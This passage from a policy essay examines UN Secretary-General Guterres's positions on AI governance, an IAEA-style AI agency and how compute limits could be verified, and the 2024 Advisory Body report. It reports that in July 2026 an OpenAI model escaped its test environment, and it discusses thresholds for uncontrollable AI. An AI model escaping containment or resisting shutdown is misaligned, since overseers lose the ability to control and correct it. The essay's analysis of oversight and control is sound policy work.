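He also doubts that fixed rules can keep up with AI. At the June 2023 briefing, where he welcomed the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, he called it "practically impossible" to settle a regulatory framework for good in a field that moves so quickly. He wanted binding international law for a few red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, and for the rest, codes of conduct that governments, companies and scientists would keep revising. A compute cap is vulnerable to this objection, because it would grow looser as training methods improved. A pause is less vulnerable, because it would stop the progress that makes rules go out of date. But Guterres seems to take that progress as given, since he told the Council in 2023 that "never again will technological innovation move as slow as it is moving today".

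The Secretary-General's climate speeches show that when he wants something to stop, he says so explicitly. In the September 2023 address that listed disruptive technologies among the existential threats, he called for an end to coal by 2030 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and by 2040 everywhere else. He also urged the G20 group of large economies to accept that new oil and gas licences were incompatible with keeping global warming to 1.5 degrees. At Davos in 2024 he named climate change and AI as existential threats in the same sentence. He then called the phaseout of fossil fuels "essential and inevitable", but for AI he asked for risk management and wider access.

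So the Secretary-General is willing to tell powerful industries to stop by specific dates. That he has made no similar demand about AI therefore looks deliberate, though it does not mean that he considered a halt and rejected it. On climate, he could rely on decades of research, an agreed temperature limit and a cheap substitute for the product he wanted to phase out. In these years there was no agreed danger level for AI, and nobody was offering a safe replacement for frontier models.

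### The benefits he sets against the danger

The other reason Guterres stops short is that he wants a great deal from AI. The UN press office headlined his 2023 speech launching the Advisory Body *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. In the speech, he described watching himself use an app to speak flawless Chinese, a language he doesn't know. Three months earlier, he had warned the Security Council about deepfakes, which use much the same technology.

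He told the Council on that earlier occasion that the finance industry expected AI to add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. He ended by calling for "a race to develop AI for good", which would help end poverty, banish hunger and cure cancer. It would be odd to call for a race, even one towards safe and reliable AI, if he thought development should slow down.

In a 2026 speech published by the United Nations, he said that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most and electricity took a century, but that "artificial intelligence does not have to wait". Türk, the UN human rights chief, drew the opposite lesson from medicine when he compared AI with new drugs, which go through long trials. Both comparisons are fair, because people die when a good drug is delayed and when a bad one is rushed to market. The comparison with drugs alone therefore doesn't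 show which mistake to fear more with AI.

The benefits Guterres lists are a weaker argument against a pause than they seem. At Davos in 2025 he mentioned earlier diagnosis of illness, tools for farmers, clearing landmines and better targeting of aid, and said that these were "real results — happening right now". They came from existing systems, which a pause would leave running. Spreading them to poor countries mainly requires money, electricity and internet access. A cure for cancer might well need better models than today's, so a pause of a year or two could delay it, and a longer halt could delay it further.

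### Does the warning distract from present harms?

Some critics think the UN should not repeat talk of extinction at all. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, responded with a *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual harms, including exploited workers, data taken on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands.

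The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that talk of an AI doomsday benefits AI companies. It reasoned that governments that believe AI is all-powerful will race to have it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial added that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks, because they appear to be the only people who understand the technology.

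Guterres left himself open to this charge in June 2023, when he said the alarm bells were loudest from AI's own developers and gave that as a reason to listen. He also told reporters that OpenAI's chief executive had recently attended a meeting of his senior management group. But he didn't take the developers entirely at their word. He noted that they were the first to say AI needed regulation, but said "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean".

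His defenders can reply that he presses both concerns, often within a minute of each other. At the June 2023 briefing he said that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing", and the United Nations' press release for the event, *Launch of Policy Brief on Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), made the same point. That September he told the General Assembly that many of the dangers "are here" rather than looming. He has also criticized the industry. In his policy brief he asked companies to give up business models that put engagement before privacy and human rights. At Davos, with business leaders in the audience, he accused some powerful tech companies of pursuing profits "with a clear disregard for human rights, personal privacy, and social impact".

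This shows that Guterres did not ignore present harms, but it doesn't quite answer the critics, who are worried about where the public's attention goes. The June 2023 briefing supports them. Guterres had called it to talk about disinformation and hate speech, and he warned reporters not to let future risks crowd out present ones, but The National still led with nuclear war. That is only one newspaper, but editors will readily choose a story about the end of the world over one about a code of conduct for social media.

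However, the critics' argument does not show that the extinction warnings are false, since a developer can profit from a true warning. The warnings have also been harder to dismiss as advertising since September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, although companies that are ahead might hope to keep their lead in a slowdown.

Guterres and the critics come closest to agreeing about corporate power. In 2024 he classed the companies' enormous and unaccountable influence over AI as an existential risk. Gebru and Bender had made that influence one of their main complaints in 2023, though they would not have called it existential. A compute cap might not do much to reduce it, since the companies that already have the best models would still have them.

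## An international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

At a June 2023 briefing, Guterres said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" what the IAEA is today. When a reporter asked him to expand, he replied that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" and because, "even if limited, it has some regulatory functions".

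Guterres's endorsement was fairly mild. He praised the IAEA's expertise first and its regulatory work second, and he didn't say what an AI agency would inspect or what it could forbid. TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation* conflated two subjects of the briefing, since he never gave the agency the task of tackling misinformation. The article also reported that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, supported the idea of an agency.

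Three weeks earlier, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had made a more detailed proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future AI far more capable than a human-level system. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed a model. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI may say, including how to handle misinformation.

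None of those powers would stop a developer from training a larger model. The post separately suggested that governments and developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year, and that the new agency could enforce the limit. Altman and his colleagues did not want to stop superintelligence altogether. They thought that doing so would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. At the June briefing, Guterres took up the idea of an agency but did not mention the limit on capability growth.

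A month later, Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity. By then he had three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). ICAO sets common standards for civil aviation and audits how well national authorities apply them, whereas the IPCC assesses published climate research and does not make rules or carry out inspections.

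The choice of which existing agency to copy would matter a great deal to an AI company. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that a body like ICAO monitors whole jurisdictions, while one like the IAEA monitors particular firms and facilities and may inspect them itself. With an agency like ICAO, a developer would deal mainly with its own government. An agency like the IPCC could only tell governments how dangerous the developer's AI models were.

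Guterres wanted the new entity to help countries benefit from AI, reduce the risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise for governments and support research on AI tools for development. The phrase "internationally-agreed" repeats his condition from June that the decision belongs to states. Adding the IPCC to the bodies he cited as models made the proposal easier to accept and even less like a restriction.

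Guterres's Advisory Body decided in 2024 not to recommend an agency. The comparison with the IAEA returned in September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, applied it to the institution that he and Finland's president were proposing, A News reported. Guterres welcomed their initiative, according to ABC Color's *Guterres respalda iniciativa de Finlandia y Noruega para reforzar el control* (2026).

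### What the IAEA does, and what it leaves to treaties

The IAEA dates from 1957, and its first task is to promote nuclear technology. Article II of its Statute, which Belfield quotes, requires it to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. This duty covers help that the agency gives or supervises, so it does not forbid a state to build a bomb with its own resources. France, a founding member, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960.

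The main limit on who may have nuclear weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which came eleven years after the IAEA was founded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises the treaty as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and in exchange the nuclear powers commit to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accept IAEA safeguards. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), states make their commitments in the NPT and the IAEA verifies compliance.

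The IAEA verifies through safeguards agreements with each state. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where it is, and keeps accounts as the material moves. Inspectors then count items, weigh containers, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They check whether each declaration is both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares these two tests to a financial audit.

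Completeness is much harder to verify, because inspectors have to look for things the state has not declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they found nothing seriously wrong at Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency can now request a special inspection when its ordinary information is insufficient, and its inspectors have wider access in states that accept an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement first drawn up in 1997. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that this access still depends on what the state has agreed to.

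Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA calls this a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. If a plant cannot account for a few grams of plutonium, it probably has a measurement problem, but a discrepancy of 8 kilograms could mean that enough material for a bomb is missing.

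If inspectors find a serious breach, the case goes to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments. The Board can cut off the agency's own assistance and refer the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency cannot close a plant or impose an embargo. Export controls are also left to states and to arrangements between them, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Board referred North Korea to the Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

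An AI agency with the same powers could therefore verify a limit on development only after governments had agreed on one. If they agreed on safety standards instead, its inspectors would check compliance with those.

### How far nuclear material and AI are alike

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress how different the two technologies are. Some differences are more serious than others, so it helps to assess the analogy part by part.

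Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). Both are scarce physical goods, and chips are in some ways easier to control. Belfield writes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden stocks are harder to detect. Chips can also be reused to train many models, unlike plutonium, which can go into only one bomb.

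A deeper problem is that AI has no counterpart to the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Physics sets the amount of plutonium that a bomb needs, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contends that AI capabilities have no equivalent. An "IAEA for AI" that failed to solve this would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. The usual substitute is a compute threshold, and several governments have chosen around 10²⁶ FLOP as the level above which models receive extra scrutiny. Belfield expects them to raise it over time. But the link between compute and ability shifts as training methods improve, while the amount of plutonium that a bomb needs stays the same.

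An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect data centres instead of enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Belfield argues that inspectors could monitor a training run much as they monitor enrichment, because both need expensive equipment and a lot of energy. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide a site that used that much power, but inspectors would find it harder to tell what the site was doing. Reactor fuel is typically below 5% uranium-235 and weapons material around 90%, so an inspector can tell from a sample which one a plant is making. No physical sample would show whether chips were training a frontier model or running one for customers, and the same chips may switch from one to the other within a week.

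Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that the private sector's leading role in AI had few parallels in other strategic technologies. This is less of an obstacle to inspections than it might seem, since private companies also own nuclear plants, and the state that signed the agreement has to let IAEA inspectors in. Belfield thinks governance of frontier AI could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, which would also leave few to inspect.

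A bigger difficulty is which states must accept inspections. The NPT requires full safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, accept inspections where they choose to. Other countries have long resented this, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the result as "structural domination". The United States and China are among the five, and an AI agency that couldn't inspect them would miss most frontier training. It would therefore need more access from them than they have ever had to give the IAEA.

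The comparison is weakest for theft. The next stocktaking should reveal that plutonium is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Guterres told the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, "can be moved around the world leaving very little trace". Belfield wrote in his 2024 paper that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which it could probably stop a cybercrime syndicate.

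Inspectors could try to watch the data leaving a building, but they could not retrieve a model once somebody had published it. An agency like the IAEA would therefore be better at monitoring how companies make frontier models than at tracking who has them afterwards. It would suit rules on development better than rules on use, though the rules on development could as easily be safety standards as limits.

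### What an inspector would have to see

Suppose governments agreed that every developer must declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company has 30,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in a large training run. Together the chips perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so they would take about 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

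The table varies the example. Its last two rows use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Belfield's figure for the largest training run possible by 2030.

| Training compute | Number of chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,000 | 2.6 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 | 96 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60,000 | 48 days |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 30,000 | 528 years |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 60 million | 96 days |

These figures are encouraging for inspectors who care only about the frontier. A secret site with 3,000 chips would take over two and a half years to reach the threshold, and one with 30,000 would need five centuries to match the largest run of 2030. The figures are less encouraging if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because faster chips would shorten all the times in the table.

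To confirm that the company's run used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, an inspector would first have to know how many chips were in the building and how fast they were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, and rates this as highly feasible in less than two years. Inspectors would probably also point their own cameras at the chips inside, to check that nobody added, removed or modified any. Annual visits would not be enough, because a 96-day run could start and finish between them.

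The inspector would also need to know what the chips had been doing. Belfield describes one method, in which the inspector sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the inspector learns nothing about the content of the work. Only a small sample of chips needs to be tested. If one chip in ten were secretly training a model, challenges to 44 randomly chosen chips would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁴) of reaching at least one of them.

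A company could still cheat by stopping a training run after 48 days, saving the half-trained model, and reporting the work as two separate runs of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each below the threshold. To catch this, inspectors would need evidence that the second run began with the weights from the first. They would then have to seek information about the model itself, one of the company's most valuable secrets. Belfield accepts that inspections would raise information security questions similar to those the IAEA faces, and he recommends pilot projects to find methods that don't leak secrets.

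The company could also train half the model in another country, or rent the chips through a subsidiary. An inspector who checked one building perfectly would know that its declaration was correct, but not whether the company's declarations were complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, but it would leave the smaller ones partly to domestic oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that many chips sit on their owners' premises, so regulating cloud companies isn't enough.

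### The dispute over the nuclear model

Belfield identifies three main criticisms of the IAEA comparison: governments do not agree about the risk, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA itself has failed. His reply to the software criticism is right for training, which needs visible buildings and machines, but much less convincing for a finished model that anybody can copy.

On agreement, he answers that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide evidence of how serious the threat is. Later events have weakened this argument. Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that in September 2025 the American delegate told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. A government that believes AI threatens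 its security may refuse foreign inspections for that very reason.

Whether the IAEA has failed depends on what it is expected to do. Belfield points to assessments that it has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for breaches. Hatz lists its enforcement troubles among the common criticisms. These views are compatible, because the IAEA detected North Korea's breach but punishing it was up to the Security Council.

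Belfield finds the IAEA's slow growth encouraging. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research and small power reactors. Its safeguards are now extensive and widely respected, and by his count 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the agency. An AI agency might likewise start with shared standards and add inspections later. But critics in Hatz's review doubt that any institution could keep up with AI, and the eleven years between the IAEA's founding and the NPT would be a very long time in this field.

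Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even where it breaks down, partly because it shows what not to do. The best example is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946. Under it, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one study Hatz reviews, it saw the proposal as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could suspect the same of a cap on AI training if American companies were ahead when it took effect.

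The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the nuclear precedent for international control of development, but governments never adopted it. The IAEA, founded eleven years later, had a much narrower role and left states free to make their own decisions about weapons unless they signed a treaty. An international body that decided which frontier models companies may train would be closer to the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA.

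### Whether an agency implies a limit

Someone can endorse an agency like the IAEA without endorsing a limit on AI development. Belfield's proposed agency, for example, would have the same two tasks as the IAEA. It "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development but rather to promote it", and it would make sure that this development is safe and secure.

Belfield's wider scheme could still stop some training. National regulators might eventually have to approve each frontier run in advance, and he thinks a run should not go ahead if they can't be assured that its risks are low enough. A separate treaty, his "NPT for AI", would stop countries that didn't follow the agency's standards from importing advanced chips. But these restrictions would come from national law and the chip treaty, and a government could join the agency without accepting either.

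*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the opposite aim. Its draft treaty would gather the vast majority of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities so that each country could confirm that the others were complying. Inspectors in both schemes would do much the same work, counting chips and checking how they were being used, but they would enforce different rules.

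An agency could make a later limit easier to agree on, because governments that distrust each other are unlikely to accept a compute cap that nobody can check. Inspectors who had spent years verifying safety standards would already have much of the equipment and access they needed to check one. Supporters of a cap therefore have good reason to want an agency, and opponents perhaps have reason to be wary of one. This is weak evidence about what Guterres wants, since he has given other reasons for supporting an agency.

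Guterres's 2023 endorsement calls for an institution that can verify compliance, which is the fourth step on the scale of requests from warnings to halts. That placement is generous for the July version, which an expert panel with no inspectors could partly satisfy. He did not combine the agency with a treaty to cap or pause training, comparable to the NPT's limits on who may have nuclear weapons.

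In November 2026, the UN secretary-general called for an AI risk management framework but did not specify whether an agency would oversee it. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked only that the oversight be "independent and credible", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he says that the world must take the developers' warnings seriously so that its capacity to manage AI keeps pace with the technology, not "to stop innovation or spread fear".

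## The Advisory Body's report and the Global Digital Compact

In October 2023, three months after welcoming calls for a new UN entity on AI, Guterres gave a group of experts a year to advise him on governing AI internationally. He chose the 39 members of his High-level Advisory Body on AI, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Governments had nominated some of the candidates, and others had answered a public call.

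The members served in a personal capacity, but some had a large stake in the outcome. One co-chair, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. The other, Carme Artigas, led AI policy in the Spanish government when Guterres appointed her. Microsoft and OpenAI each had an executive in the group. The group also included at least one informed advocate of a pause, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter of March 2023.

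The UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference, annexed to its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), allowed members to make detailed recommendations on "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency", but required them to respect existing UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". It would be hard to recommend a compute cap that respected all of these.

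The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), which has the same title as the final report, proposed seven functions for international AI governance and ranked them by how "hard", or powerful, an institution would have to be. The softest was scanning for risks and building scientific consensus. The next four were making national rules compatible, mediating between safety standards, helping countries train and test models across borders, and pooling data, computing power and talent for development goals. The sixth was reporting and peer review. The hardest was drawing up norms and holding states and companies to them, which could involve monitoring, verification and enforcement.

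Even an agency at the top of this ladder would not necessarily limit development, since it could enforce a ban on social scoring without restricting training. In a press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) described the functions as tasks for a "potential institution". *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, published by Tech Policy Press, asked whether the UN should build new institutions, rely on its existing bodies, or just be "a kind of global scold".

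### The seven recommendations

The final report appeared on 19 September 2024, after more than 40 meetings with governments and other groups and over 250 written submissions. It contains seven recommendations.

1. An international scientific panel of independent experts would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. It could publish extra reports when new dangers emerged.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare their rules. States could also tell each other, voluntarily, about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies.
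3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and look for gaps. The members had found that standards bodies have no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency".
4. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world. Researchers and officials could go to them for teaching, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI would pay for shared computing power, data sets and models in countries that could not afford their own. The members put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023.
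6. A global AI data framework would set common principles on where training data comes from and how developers may use it. It would also encourage data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on behalf of its owners.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six projects and advise the Secretary-General.

None of these recommendations would limit AI development, and the network and the fund would increase it by helping more people train models. Most of those models would be small or medium-sized. The UN AI Advisory Body said it preferred a future with many such models to one in which fewer and fewer corporations build larger and more powerful ones. It wanted to achieve this by helping newcomers and did not suggest holding back the leading developers. On the scale from warnings to halts, the recommendations go no further than safety standards, and the UN would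 only collect and discuss standards that other organisations had written.

### Why the members did not recommend an agency

The Advisory Body's members wrote that they "do not currently recommend" an international AI agency. Many of the people they consulted thought states would have to accept treaty obligations before anyone created an institution to monitor and enforce them. Governments had also shown little interest in "an expensive new organization", and the members wanted proposals the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

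The point about treaties has some force, since inspectors need a rule to check. But nuclear history doesn't show that the treaty must come first, because the IAEA was already inspecting some reactors when states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The lack of appetite reflects politics and could exist even if the danger were extreme. It also wasn't universal, since some organisations asked the members for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

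The word "currently" matters, because the report ends with several pages on what might change the answer. If AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", the members wrote, states might need to consider an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. They suggested three possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

- the prospect of somebody developing AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
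- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was absent from the AI systems of 2024.

Crossing one of these thresholds would give governments a reason to begin talks, and the members added that the decision would "naturally" lie with member states. It would not oblige any developer to stop, or even to add a safeguard. The members proposed no way of measuring the thresholds and named nobody to announce that AI had crossed one, though they did suggest that the scientific panel could commission research on the question.

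The agency the Advisory Body imagined would write safety standards, monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance with international obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. The list does not include licences, caps or the enforcement powers mentioned earlier in the same passage.

The members warned that if governments waited for a visible threat, their response might come "too late", because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque. They proposed continued scientific assessment and dialogue, which helps only if governments can act quickly once warned. In one of the precedents they cited, governments acted slowly. They banned the use of chemical weapons in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but the Chemical Weapons Convention followed only in 1993.

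### Red lines and the pace of development

The Advisory Body's members came closest to a limit on development when they discussed biology. They described the limits scientists placed on gene-splicing research in 1975, which required a level of containment based on each experiment's estimated risk. Some high-risk experiments were in effect off limits if nobody could guarantee containment. The members also mentioned human cloning as an example of a "red line" that "may one day be needed in the context of AI research".

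The UN AI Advisory Body was more explicit in a footnote, where it listed prohibitions on developing "uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems" among the topics that a future gathering might debate. Such a prohibition would be a halt, the last step of the scale, for one class of system, but the suggestion was exploratory.

The cloning example is weaker than the Advisory Body's members seem to have thought. They wrote of "the ban on human cloning", but UN member states had agreed only on an ambiguous declaration. Gene splicing is a more useful precedent. A similar rule for AI would forbid developers to train or test models they could not reliably contain and would allow most other work, though someone would still have to decide what counts as reliable containment.

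The report's firmest red lines concern weapons. The members considered it essential to define unlawful uses of military AI, including letting it select and attack targets autonomously. They also backed the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, which 120 states supported at the time.

The members wrote that the race to build and deploy AI "defies traditional regulatory systems" and tests humanity's ability to respond in time. They recommended that institutions keep pace with the technology through "agile" governance. They did not recommend slowing the technology down, although an open letter had called for a six-month pause only eighteen months earlier.

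### The survey of experts

In May 2024, the office of Guterres's technology envoy surveyed AI experts on the members' behalf, and 348 people from 68 countries replied. Of the respondents, 74% expected technical change in AI to accelerate over the next 18 months. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that AI's harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the same period.

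Damage to information, such as disinformation and impersonation, worried the most people (78%). States' use of AI in armed conflict came next (75%), followed by inequality in the control of AI (74%) and malicious use by criminals or terrorists (72%). Fewer than half were worried about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, the category that covered loss of human control.

This supports the members' caution about an agency less than it seems to. The question covered only 18 months, so an expert who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". That period ended in November 2025, eight months before an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. The survey also asked whether harms would grow, not how bad the worst case would be. The respondents came mostly from the contact lists of the envoy's office and the Advisory Body, so they were not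 a random sample of experts.

On a scale from 1 to 5, experts from Western Europe and the countries the UN groups with it, including the United States, rated their concern about loss of control at 2.95 on average, compared with 3.28 among experts from everywhere else. This contradicts the common idea that loss of control is mainly a rich-country worry. Both groups still put it near the bottom of the list, far below disinformation.

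### What member states kept

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report appeared, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Negotiators had already seen the interim report, but the final one must have come too late to change much, because they had been working on drafts for months. The Compact is a General Assembly resolution, so it contains political promises rather than treaty obligations.

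A draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* dated 26 June 2024 included an objective to improve the governance of AI "and emerging technologies". In the adopted text, that objective covers only AI. The table compares the Advisory Body's recommendations with what states agreed.

| Recommendation | What states agreed in the Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | To establish one within the UN | Kept |
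| Twice-yearly policy dialogue | To start a Global Dialogue within the UN | Kept, without the twice-yearly schedule |
| AI standards exchange | To call on standards bodies to work together | Weakened |
| Capacity development network | To help countries, especially developing ones, build AI capacity | Kept as a goal, without the network |
| Global fund for AI | To ask the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Postponed |
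| Global AI data framework | To discuss data governance in a UN working group | Replaced by talks |
| AI office | To await a proposal for an office covering digital technology | Broadened beyond AI |

Less survived of the recommendations that would have cost more or committed governments further to common rules. The proposals for the panel and the dialogue survived most fully. The Compact requires the panel to have "balanced geographic representation", according to the ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, and both bodies now exist under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

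States also promised to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. This promise could one day support a safety standard, but the Compact doesn't specify how much oversight is enough or who would check. It creates no agency, sets no red line for AI research and includes none of the three thresholds.

### Consensus and the gravest risks

Anybody who thinks AI might kill everyone could reasonably find the final report timid. The members mentioned extinction as one of the "extremes" that discussions of AI often fall into, and they chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks. They put the possible ban on uncontrollable AI in a footnote. They also counted governments' reluctance as a reason not to recommend an agency, which is odd for independent experts, since politicians can decide for themselves what they are willing to support.

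The way the group worked probably contributed to this. The report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point in it. The group included both AI executives and their critics, who could agree fairly easily on a scientific panel because it threatened nobody's business, but would have had much more trouble agreeing on which models nobody should build.

Most governments had barely taken part in international discussions of AI. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country. A government in that position has little reason to pay for inspectors, and might well suspect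 that a limit on AI was meant to keep its country behind. It needs a say in the decisions and some evidence it trusts before it will agree to much.

Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) illustrates what supporters hoped for. The organisation, which had worked closely with the members throughout the year, had welcomed the project as a chance for the UN to lead coordination in a "fractured ecosystem" of AI governance. The members drew a similar lesson from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel: countries need a shared understanding of a problem before they will accept a common policy.

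This reply justifies starting with a panel and a dialogue, but not leaving the thresholds so vague. The United States and China, whose consent matters most for any limit on frontier training, already had plenty of expertise. The members could have asked the panel to define each threshold within a year or two, and asked governments to promise to meet if the panel found that AI had crossed one. That would have cost very little and required no agency. It would also have given poorer countries a part in deciding what counts as too dangerous.

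### Have the conditions been met?

The strongest evidence concerns uncontrollable or uncontainable AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's test environment failed to contain one of its models, and both co-chairs of the Scientific Panel warned that control of AI is not guaranteed. The UN AI Advisory Body required only the prospect of such systems, so this evidence is relevant even though one failure doesn't prove that nobody can build a better test environment.

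A sceptic could object that this sets the bar too low. The Advisory Body's members wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI well enough to fully control its outputs, and they evidently did not think this was enough to start a formal process, so they must have had something more serious in mind. A model's escape from a leading developer's own test environment is a good candidate, so this threshold has probably been crossed. Repeated escapes after developers had improved their isolation would be stronger evidence, as would a model that kept running elsewhere after its developer tried to shut it down.

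The same incident did not involve an untraceable system, however, because OpenAI confirmed that the model was its own. An AI agent would qualify if it did serious harm and competent investigators failed to find out who had launched it. This is possible in principle, because anyone can alter a published model and run it anonymously. But the members wrote about the deployment of such systems, so a documented case is needed.

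Superintelligence is the hardest to judge because the members didn't define it. Outperforming the best specialists in one field would be weak evidence of it at most, while outperforming them in nearly every field, or designing its own successors with little human help, would be much stronger evidence. The members' judgement that no AI showed such qualities applied to the systems of 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply it to those of 2026 without a new assessment.

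By the members' own criteria, there is now a fairly good case for starting formal talks on a stronger institution. The practical obstacles they described have changed less. No treaty sets limits on frontier training that an agency could verify, and the United States has rejected centralised international control of AI. Norway and Finland have since proposed an institution, but neither is a leading developer of frontier models. A mandate for negotiators, money in the UN budget, or an offer from Washington or Beijing to admit inspectors would be better evidence that governments have become more willing to create one.

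## Shared evidence: the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

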